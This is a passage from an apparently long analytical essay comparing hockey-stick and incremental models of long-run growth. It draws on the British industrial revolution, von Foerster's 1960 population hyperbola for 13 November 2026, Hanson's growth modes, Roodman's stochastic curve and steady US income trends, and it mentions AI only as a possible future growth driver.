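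A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue at 0.60% a year would have slightly overestimated the size of the economy in the 1750s. For the 1850s, the same forecast would have put the economy at about 2.5 times its size in 1700, when it had actually grown to between six and seven times that size. The incremental model would have done well for fifty years and then failed badly, though it would not have obviously broken down in any single year.

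The case for a break is weaker for income per person, which grew no faster in the early nineteenth century than in the best earlier half-centuries. Gross world product also rises with population, so the long-run hockey-stick models treat Britain's rising living standards and growing population as a single acceleration.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that lower growth estimates are no reason to abandon the idea of an industrial revolution, since people used the term for decades before anyone equated it with economic growth. National totals also hide fast change in one sector. Industrial output grew by 0.63% a year in 1700–1759, 1.54% in 1759–1801 and 3.00% in 1801–1851, while agricultural growth stayed below 1% throughout. As with the first farmers, a sector can grow very fast for a long time before it is large enough to have much effect on the national total.

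The British record therefore supports a slow form of the hockey-stick model over the incremental one. The growth rate rose several times over and stayed high, as the model requires, but the rise took about a century. One country's record is not enough to determine whether this was a separate step or part of one long acceleration, because that depends on how curves fit the whole of history.

### What caused it, and whether it could happen again

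A forecaster needs to know whether the industrial revolution had the kind of cause that recurs. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed. Explanations of the industrial revolution have quite different implications for whether a similar cause could arise again.

Some historians look for a single trigger, often the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the crown and, on this account, made property and investment safer. But if Bouscasse and colleagues are right that productivity began to grow almost a century earlier, the political changes may have helped growth continue but cannot have started it. The alternatives they suggest are the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers, printing and literacy, and overseas trade. If any of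 these was a lucky accident, we can learn almost nothing from the past about when another might come, because a single accident doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

Others attribute the acceleration to a threshold in knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr argues that earlier inventions tended to stall because nobody understood why they worked, which made them hard to improve or adapt. By the eighteenth century, Europeans had built up enough knowledge of nature, and made it easy enough to find, that one invention could lead to the next. Such a threshold makes the acceleration less of an accident, but a society crosses it only once. To expect another acceleration, one would have to identify another constraint on invention that could be lifted.

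*Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, describes a different threshold, which the economy reaches without any outside trigger. The paper is part of the search for a unified growth theory, a single model of both the long stagnation and modern growth. In its model, a larger population produces more new technology, and at first the gains mostly feed more people. Faster technical change gradually makes education more valuable, and eventually parents have fewer children and educate them more. Extra output then raises incomes instead of increasing the population.

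This theory fits the hockey-stick model better because it includes a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. It also explains why the loop could weaken, since richer families now have fewer children. Growth could accelerate again only if something other than population produced ideas and grew with output.

The English evidence fits it only loosely. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, but productivity was growing in 1630 and not in 1300, so population size alone cannot explain the difference. A defender can reply that ideas crossed borders and that the England of 1630 had three more centuries of accumulated knowledge. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 also does not rule out very slow progress. Its margin of error is about 1% per decade either way, and Bouscasse and colleagues note that the tiny growth rate implied by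 world population figures for 1200 to 1500 falls within that margin.

The third explanation is cheap energy. Before steam engines, most energy came from land, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires, so a growing economy ran short of land. Coal removed that constraint. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land mattered as much as it did before the industrial revolution, and nineteenfold if it mattered only as much as it did in 1860. Easing a constraint can therefore multiply the effect of inventions even if the pace of invention doesn't increase.

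But steam came too late to explain how the industrial revolution began. Crafts estimates that it added only 0.014 percentage points to annual productivity growth from 1760 to 1830. Land could have become less important before steam had much effect, because coal was already used for heating and imported cotton and timber drew on land abroad. Broadberry combines several causes, arguing that inventors in a society shaped by the Enlightenment responded to the relative costs of labour, capital and energy in Britain.

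If the energy account is right, growth could accelerate in a similar way whenever something cheap and plentiful replaces the input that limits it. How far the acceleration goes would depend on which input becomes scarce next. The energy account makes another acceleration more plausible than the trigger account does, but it cannot be used to predict when one would happen. The evidence does not single out one cause, and Crafts describes the explanation for faster technical progress as still controversial.

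### What contemporaries expected

The leading economists of the time did not expect anything like what happened. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought the division of labour and larger markets could make a country much richer. But he also thought each country could reach the full wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. He believed China's economy had been stationary for centuries. Smith mentions an early steam engine only to tell the story of a boy who found a way to make one of its valves work without him.

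In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus projected the growth of Britain's population and food supply over a century. He started with seven million people and assumed that the population, if unchecked, would double every 25 years, while the food supply would grow by the same amount in each 25-year period. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. The food supply in his projection followed a straight line, one of the incremental curves. He expected hunger, disease and delayed marriage to hold the population down to what the food could support.

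In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo argued that a growing population would have to farm ever poorer land. Food prices would rise, profits would fall and investment would eventually stop. He expected better machinery and farming to interrupt this decline from time to time, but not to reverse it.

Some writers were more hopeful than Malthus, who wrote partly against the Marquis de Condorcet's claim that human progress had no fixed limit. But Condorcet was expressing a general belief in reason and science, and he did not forecast a new rate of economic growth.

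Contemporaries had little evidence with which to do better. National accounts did not exist, and before the first census in 1801 people still argued over whether the population was rising or falling. Real wages had stagnated through the eighteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, which kept productivity gains from showing up in wages.

Even with Broadberry's figures, an observer in 1800 would have seen mixed signals. Total output was growing faster than in any earlier half-century since 1270, which was a real sign of change. But output per person was growing only about half as fast as it had after the Black Death or the Civil War, and both of those surges had faded. Long periods of prosperity in Rome, Song China and Holland had also ended. An observer taking the outside view would have predicted from those cases that Britain's prosperity would end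 too.

Land had limited the English economy, as Smith, Malthus and Ricardo believed, and the return of wages and population to their old levels by 1630 is what Malthus's theory would predict. But they wrongly assumed that land would keep limiting growth as tightly as before, when its importance in production was about to fall by almost half.

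## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, argued in *Doomsday* that the more people there were, the faster their number would grow. This was nearly the opposite of the view of Malthus and Ricardo, who expected scarce land to hold the population down. *Doomsday* fitted a hyperbola to past estimates of world population and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed. A month before it, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion. Few hyperbolic forecasts have reached their predicted date, so this one offers an unusually complete test of the model.

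### The formula and its fit

The paper uses 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fits them best is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date. The bracket is the number of years left. Because the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960 the next doubling would have taken about 34 years, and in 2016 only about five and a half. In the general equation for growth curves given earlier, B comes to 1.01, almost exactly the simplest hyperbola.

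The estimates typically lie within about 7% of the curve, and the paper puts the date of infinity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The data may not determine even the decade, because the curve, which readers can adjust by eye in *End of the world in 2026?*, still fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 and infinity around 2100.

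Von Foerster and his co-authors thought the date was robust because earlier observers could have found it too. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population estimates available in their own times. But the result depends on where the record starts. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay on the forecast by the economist Javier Birchenall, who considers an observer in 200 BCE extending the trend since the beginning of farming. That observer would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

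The formula also gives an odd result when run backwards. It implies about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper includes this date, with the caveat that its assumptions lose their meaning so far back.

### How the forecast performed

The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded United Nations estimates. It also includes an incremental forecast, which starts from the same point in 1960 and holds growth at 1.48% a year, the formula's rate for that year. Populations are in billions.

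| Year | Formula | Steady 1.48% growth | Recorded | Formula ÷ recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 4.35 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.79 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 63.0 | 7.20 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong, because the population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the population began to fall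 behind around 1993.

Up to 2000 the hyperbola was slightly closer to the actual population than steady growth was. By 2020 steady growth was 13% too low, while the hyperbola gave more than three times the actual population. Hyperbolic forecasts are risky because, near the date of infinity, a model that has been slightly more accurate for forty years can become useless within the next twenty.

The population's growth rate fell short of the formula before its total did. During the 1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4% a year, but the population grew by less than 2%. In the 1990s the formula required 3.1%, and actual growth was about 1.4%. The totals still fit well in 1990 because the population had built up a lead over the formula in the 1960s, which it was now losing. Slate Star Codex's *1960* puts the break at 1961, which is too early for the totals but close to the peak in the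 growth rate. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts that peak at about 2.3% in 1963.

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date of infinite population is 2032, the late end of the range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 22 billion people for 2024.

The table supports only a modest version of the claim, often made by the formula's admirers, that it was more accurate than expert projections. Birchenall writes that it "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections" in the 1960s and 1970s, when demographers kept underestimating growth. But in 1980 the formula was about 10% too low, so the only underestimates it can have improved on were even lower. Some demographers did better over a longer period. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was within a few percent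 of the actual figure, while the formula was off by about an eighth.

### More people, more ideas, more food

In the usual S-curve model of animal populations, crowding slows growth because each additional animal competes for the same food. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. Humanity as a whole then plays a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. This gives a reason for growth to speed up as the population gets larger, but the mechanism is vague.

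Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a more precise one. In this model every person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea. Anyone can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population improves technology faster:

growth rate of technology = π × p

Here p is the population and π is the contribution of each person. Better technology produces more food, and the population expands until income per person is back at subsistence. How far it expands depends on α, the same measure of land scarcity as in the study of English productivity. With α at 0.54, the English figure before 1760, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 1.9% more people. Combining the two steps gives

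growth rate of population = (π / α) × p

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which again gives the B = 1 hyperbola. More people produce more ideas, more ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people.

Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate of world population on its size, using estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, and size alone accounted for about 92% of the variation. Von Foerster's formula implies almost the same slope, with growth of 0.52% a year at a population of one billion. Both were fitted to the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent data sets would be.

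The oldest data are the weakest. Kremer's three figures for before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson objected that Deevey's estimates never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that Deevey cited no other sources for them. Many of the later figures come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which is not much more reliable.

Even if every figure were correct, the high share of explained variation would hide some large misses. In Kremer's series, as summarised in a paper by the economist Brad DeLong on Equitable Growth's site, the population rises from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000. Growth therefore fell from about 0.12% a year before the year 1 to about 0.04% a year over the next thousand years. Kremer's model predicts that it should have more than tripled, because the second period began with more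 than three times as many people. This failure barely lowers the share of explained variation, because both rates are tiny beside the 2% of the twentieth century and the few recent periods with very large populations dominate the fit.

Yakovenko's more recent *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* also shortens the period over which the hyperbola holds. It re-examines estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first, at about 0.05% a year, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The early rate is close to the 0.04% that Zahid and his co-authors found for foragers. Yakovenko's early data are no better than Kremer's, so they do not prove that growth was steady before 1700, but they show that the same kind of record can support a constant rate for most of its length.

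### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, which avoids the problem of fitting a curve to one long series. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If people everywhere started with similar technology and lived at a similar density, the largest landmass had the most people. It should therefore have produced the most ideas and, by the time the regions were back in contact, had the best technology and the densest population.

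The outcome broadly matches this. Around 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and mainland Australia about 0.03. The Old World also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities, and then Australia, whose people lived by foraging. Tasmanians used simpler tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island died out. Estimates of Tasmania's population density are too uncertain to show whether it was higher or lower than the mainland's, so Tasmania ranks below the mainland only on its tools.

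This is better evidence than the regression, since the regions could not copy one another's inventions. But they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to domestication, and much of Australia is dry. Better land would support more people and might encourage farming even if population had no effect on invention. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Kremer's comparison makes it plausible that isolation and small populations slow technology down, but it cannot show that the growth rate is proportional to population, as the hyperbola requires.

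Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, takes a similar middle position in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He finds that von Foerster's model matches the data from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century extraordinarily well, and thinks the match may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. But he argues that nobody could have expected the model to work as a forecast.

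### How the loop broke

Critics in the 1960s correctly pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, but the forecast failed long before that limit mattered. Under the formula, the doubling time does not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025. Actual growth peaked more than sixty years earlier, at a rate that would double the population in about thirty years.

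Food did not run out either. The paper had predicted "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations, and for the world as a whole it largely has. The forecast failed at the last step of the loop, where more food leads to more people. In Kremer's model, families turn any extra output into more surviving children, but in the twentieth century richer families increasingly had fewer children than they could afford to feed, a change demographers call the demographic transition. IBTimes UK attributes it to easier access to contraception, more education and employment for women, and the growth of cities. According to Ediev, surveys almost everywhere now find that people want about two children.

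He adds that growth would have slowed even without smaller families, because much of the acceleration came from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survive, further progress in medicine can add little to population growth. Part of the apparent feedback was therefore a one-time gain, and no one could tell from a curve fitted during that gain how much of it was left.

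Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant by halving the birth rate, and they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. The global birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, largely because of decisions by individual families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objects that critics treat a tongue-in-cheek argument for self-regulation as a failed prophecy. The forecast was conditional, as the 1960 paper's subtitle makes plain. But the condition was that growth would continue as it had for two thousand years, and anyone who accepts a hyperbolic forecast has to accept that assumption.

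The United Nations now expects the world population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average increase of less than 0.4% a year. Kremer's regression line would give growth of over 4% a year for a population of the present size.

Slate Star Codex extends the explanation to the economy. Before the transition, more output meant more people and so more inventors. Afterwards it mostly meant more goods per person, and a tractor can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything. On this account, world output stopped accelerating around 1960 because the supply of inventors stopped accelerating. The timing fits, though the post acknowledges that the connection is loose. Populations in the leading economies levelled off earlier than the world's, a growing share of their people became researchers, and new ideas may have become harder to find. Some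 of these changes would speed growth and others would slow it, so the end of hyperbolic population growth cannot by itself explain why output growth settled at the rate it did.

### What each side learns from it

Supporters of the incremental model treat the forecast as a warning against turning a historical pattern into a law. Birchenall extends this warning to AI, accepting that present rates of progress may be real and important but denying that they make endless acceleration unavoidable. He is equally wary of extrapolating decline. To show why, he gives a mock forecast in which the whole world shrinks at Japan's natural rate of population loss, 0.77% a year, until nobody is left.

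Every hyperbolic growth trend must eventually fail, because nothing can reach infinity. This argument for incremental forecasts is weaker than it seems, because it doesn't show when the trend will fail. Someone who used it in 1750 to predict that population growth would soon stop accelerating would have been wrong for two centuries, during which the population more than tripled.

Supporters of the hockey-stick model reply that something else could replace the link the loop lost. Slate Star Codex suggests that AI could once again turn money into researchers, since a richer economy could pay for more copies. In the comments, its author Scott Alexander adds that the loop needs extra spending to keep buying extra research. AI that merely helps human researchers may not be enough, because if one system doubles a researcher's progress, a second might not triple it.

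The population record cannot show whether AI will meet that condition, but it does give a reason to examine each link separately. Von Foerster and his co-authors correctly defended the link that worried their contemporaries, the food supply, but they were wrong about births, where growth began to slow within a few years of publication while the population totals still seemed to confirm the formula.

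## Ten thousand years of world output: one accelerating curve or several steps

The hyperbola stopped fitting population because richer families had fewer children. Output can keep rising without more births, so gross world product might still follow an accelerating path. Two models of its growth dominate the debate. Hanson describes a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Roodman, in a paper he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, fits a single curve on which growth keeps speeding up, with random shocks along the way. Both are hockey-stick models, and both rely on figures that are mostly estimates.

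### Where the numbers come from

Roodman built his output series by multiplying population by income per person. For population he mostly used the atlas by McEvedy and Jones. For income he used Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. For the dates in between he assumed income rose and fell with population. That assumption fails for the Black Death. In his series income per person drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think European survivors became richer.

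Income per person rises by only about 40% in the series between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Most of the growth in output over that period therefore comes from population growth, and the output figures have all the weaknesses of the population estimates. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but much of this agreement comes from copying, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they did "not often" pull numbers out of the sky. The HYDE database gives a possible error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

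Earlier figures are less reliable. Hanson rejected Deevey's old estimates and used two others, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman objects to both. The first comes from genetic evidence, which indicates how many people left descendants rather than how many were alive. The second comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, in which the stated land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The larger figure would be more than double the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, and it would eliminate the steady growth among foragers that Hanson describes. Roodman instead went back to Deevey's numbers because he saw no clear improvement on them, and he prefers results that start in 10,000 BCE.

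### Hanson's growth modes

Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down as its size begins to limit them. Very rarely, Hanson argues, one keeps its pace until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at that rate. His preferred model has three growth modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Times faster than the mode before | Output multiplied by about |
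|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 | 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 | 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 | 590 so far |

There was no economy before foraging, so Hanson compares the foraging economy's growth with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

An extra parameter, a, sets how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, total output is

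(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In Hanson's model, the parameter a sets how suddenly the economy switches from one growth mode to the next. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. When a is 1, the outputs of the two modes add up. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that farming pushed foraging aside because both needed the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

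The industrial transition is so gradual in this model that industry does not become the larger part of output until 2020. Hanson acknowledges that much of the non-farm economy of 2000 would then have to belong to the farming mode. A plain sum of modes avoids this problem but needs a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, which takes over in 1730. Hanson finds no natural interpretation for this mode and thinks it only smooths the transition from farming to industry. If a step model needs extra steps to fit a gradual transition, the case for distinct steps is weaker.

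Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming it will be faster than industry by one of the three past factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, output would grow by a larger factor within six years than it had in the previous two million years. Both the forecast and his confidence in it have varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In May 2000 he thought a very dramatic change within a century was likely, but by December he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles output in days. In *Testing My Growth Model* he expects doubling every month or faster.

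Hanson checked his method by fitting both versions to data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

The years since 2000 offer another test. When two modes are equal in size, total growth is the average of their growth rates, so the preferred version implies growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020. In Roodman's series, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used a series by Brad DeLong, who added a fourfold gain between 1800 and 2000 for better and more varied goods, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding that to recent growth gives about 4.4%, which is still well short of 5.7% but much closer to the 4.7% implied by the plain sum.

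### Roodman's curve and its shocks

Roodman starts from the equation given earlier, in which the growth rate is s × y^B, and adds a constant for decay and a random shock at every instant. A shock changes output and, because output determines the growth rate, also changes growth from then on.

If a plague halves output, an economy growing exponentially loses one doubling time and then grows as fast as before. If B is 0.55, the growth rate also falls by about a third, and the time left until output becomes infinite increases by 46%. An economy with 1,000 years to go would then have 1,460, while one with ten years to go would be delayed by less than five. Early accidents therefore affect the timing far more than late ones. Kremer's regression leaves this out because it attaches an error to each observation without letting the error affect later growth.

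Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories, all starting from the output of 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, as might happen if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years early. In others, output is still finite in 5000 CE. The median date for reaching infinity is 1527 CE. If the model is right, an economic takeoff was almost certain to come eventually, but its date depended largely on luck.

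His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The estimate is eleven standard errors above zero, so a single constant growth rate cannot describe the whole record. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but only if the model has the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

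The choice of data moves the estimates.

| Data used | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
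| DeLong's series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date. Lowering the earliest ones by more than 60% delays it by only three years. Recent data matter much more. Roodman's series gives 2031 if it stops in 2000, and adding the next nineteen years of ordinary growth delays the date by sixteen years. The date from DeLong's series has already passed, as has the 2004 date from the best-fitting hyperbola in Hanson's paper.

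In one fit that adds Deevey's three estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE and uses yearly data after 1950, the model gives an economy starting a million years ago a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman allows that we may be the descendants of a very lucky species. His other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

He also tested whether the model could have predicted each stage of history. For each date he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated thousands of continuations and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90%, even though the earlier data by then included part of the industrial revolution. All the observations since 1990 are low. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, high and low results would be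 mixed together. Three high results in a row followed by a run of low ones suggest that growth comes in episodes, which favours Hanson's description over a smooth curve.

The shortfall is still growing. A hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has to grow by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. World output has grown far more slowly. The model does even worse with income per person, where the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

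Roodman's theoretical case is stronger than the recent fit. He argues that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If output feeds back into everything that produces it, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a forecast of limitless wealth.

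### Whether growth was speeding up before 1700

All of Roodman's estimates of B come from records that include the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel argues that such records cannot establish a long acceleration. If a world had no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, a regression on the whole record would give a B well above zero, although growth changed only once. Only evidence from before the change could distinguish a long acceleration from a single change.

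Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one date at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, the acceleration again disappeared until the industrial revolution.

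He trusts the data too little to conclude that growth was steady. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. As alternatives to the hyperbola, he considers a single change around the industrial revolution and a series of three S-curves, each starting with a breakthrough and then slowing. The alternative he finds most likely is irregular growth in each era, under a rough ceiling on how fast that era's economy could grow.

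Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong number. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as growth in proportion to size, which means a B of 1. But any B above 0 makes growth accelerate and eventually sends the curve to infinity, so the test should be whether B exceeds 0. Garfinkel accepted the point. His interval excludes 1, but it includes both 0 and 0.43, which Roodman gets from one version of his output series, and it ends just short of the preferred 0.55. The figures before 1700 are therefore evidence against the simplest hyperbola, but they cannot distinguish constant growth from moderate acceleration.

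Christiano's main objection is that Hanson's model has too many adjustable parameters. Hanson's preferred version has eight, made up of a growth rate and a starting level for each of three exponential modes, plus one number for each of the two transitions. A plain hyperbola has three. A more flexible model will almost always fit better, so Hanson's average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the hyperbola, is less impressive than it looks. Even if steps and curves are equally plausible in general, the probability of steps is divided among many possible rates and dates, so any particular set of steps starts out less probable. Christiano had also found that two spliced exponentials often fit simulated histories well, even though growth in those histories accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks.

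This argument makes Hanson's exact modes less likely, but it doesn't establish the smooth curve. Garfinkel gives at least as much weight to what economic historians report about how foraging, farming and industrial societies worked. He also points out that China had about thirty times Britain's population and made negligible technical progress while Britain industrialised, which is odd if the number of people drives invention. Christiano answers that a lag of a few centuries is ordinary noise on this timescale. That is true of Roodman's model, but it also means the model explains very little about the industrial revolution. Christiano expected Roodman's curve to do better than a series of exponentials in a fair statistical comparison, but nobody in the exchange ran one.

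Christiano's best evidence for an early acceleration comes from population growth. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is far more plausible. He concedes that the error could easily be that large. The evidence for acceleration between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution therefore depends heavily on the estimate of world population in the year 1, which HYDE's compilers think could be off by 75%.

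Whether growth looks like steps or a curve may also depend partly on scale. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes observes that each invention or reform gives a boost that fades as it spreads. Growth looks exponential when the boosts come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. A long record can therefore look smooth even though each cause was a separate step.

### Why steps do not bring back steady growth

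Even if the critics of the hyperbola are right, steady modern growth doesn't mean that growth will continue at this rate, because growth is steady in the middle of every mode. A farmer in the year 1000 who expected slow growth to continue because it had lasted several millennia would eventually have been wrong.

Roodman argues against Garfinkel by extending Hanson's logic further than Hanson did. If the next growth mode doubles output in days or weeks, then within months it will have doubled output as many times as farming did. The mode after that would arrive almost at once and double output in seconds. Garfinkel agrees that his view makes less difference than it might seem. Growth has jumped twice, and he thinks this alone should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, though below what the hyperbola implies.

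A forecaster who defends steady growth has to argue that the steps are over. One commenter proposes that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that we have found most of them in the past 200 years, in which case growth will eventually fall towards zero. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that the steps are all behind us. Either view may be right, but supporting it requires evidence about what remains to be invented, which the shape of past growth doesn't provide.

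### What two or three transitions can support

Hanson's forecast of a next mode rests on two changes in economic growth and a comparison with animal brains that he admits is not obviously about output. The doubling time he predicts depends on how he joins the modes. His preferred version gives about two weeks. The plain sum fits almost as well but gives anything from 18 days to four years, because its extra mode splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps. If his fitted doubling time for industry is replaced with the 19 years that output actually took to double after 2000, industry is only about 48 times as fast as farming, and another step of that size would produce a doubling time of nearly five months.

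The timing is even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next one begins, Hanson's preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when he published. He then measured the length of a mode differently and got 2067 and 2075, or 2120 using the brain comparison. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether the next step is overdue or modes have no typical length.

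Even the probability of another step depends mostly on the forecaster's prior assumptions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases observed. Foraging and farming each gave way to faster growth, so the rule gives a 3 in 4 chance that industry will too. A more sceptical forecaster who starts with one imaginary success and five failures gets 3 in 8 from the same history. Both calculations assume that industry is another case of the same kind, and neither estimates when the next step would happen.

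## Steady trends: incomes since 1870, computer chips and other technologies

The best evidence for the incremental model is recent and comes from one country, the United States. Income per person there has grown by just under 2% a year since 1870, faster than in Britain during its industrial revolution, and Americans have become nearly twenty times richer. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, income per person follows close to a straight line. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones describe even the Great Depression as a persistent but not permanent departure from that line.

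Extending that line has worked well. Charles Jones found in 1995 that a steady growth rate fitted to American income per person from 1880 to 1929 would have forecast 1987 income with an error of only about 5%, despite the Depression, the Second World War and the arrival of the computer. By comparison, the 1960 population hyperbola gave almost eight times the actual population after 64 years.

The American income record is narrower than the long series for world output because it leaves out population growth and follows a country that stayed at the technological frontier. Coefficient Giving notes that the trend is less striking in England and Western Europe. But world output doesn't contradict the American trend, since AI Impacts finds that world growth fell well behind its long-run accelerating trend during the twentieth century.

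### Why economists find this puzzling

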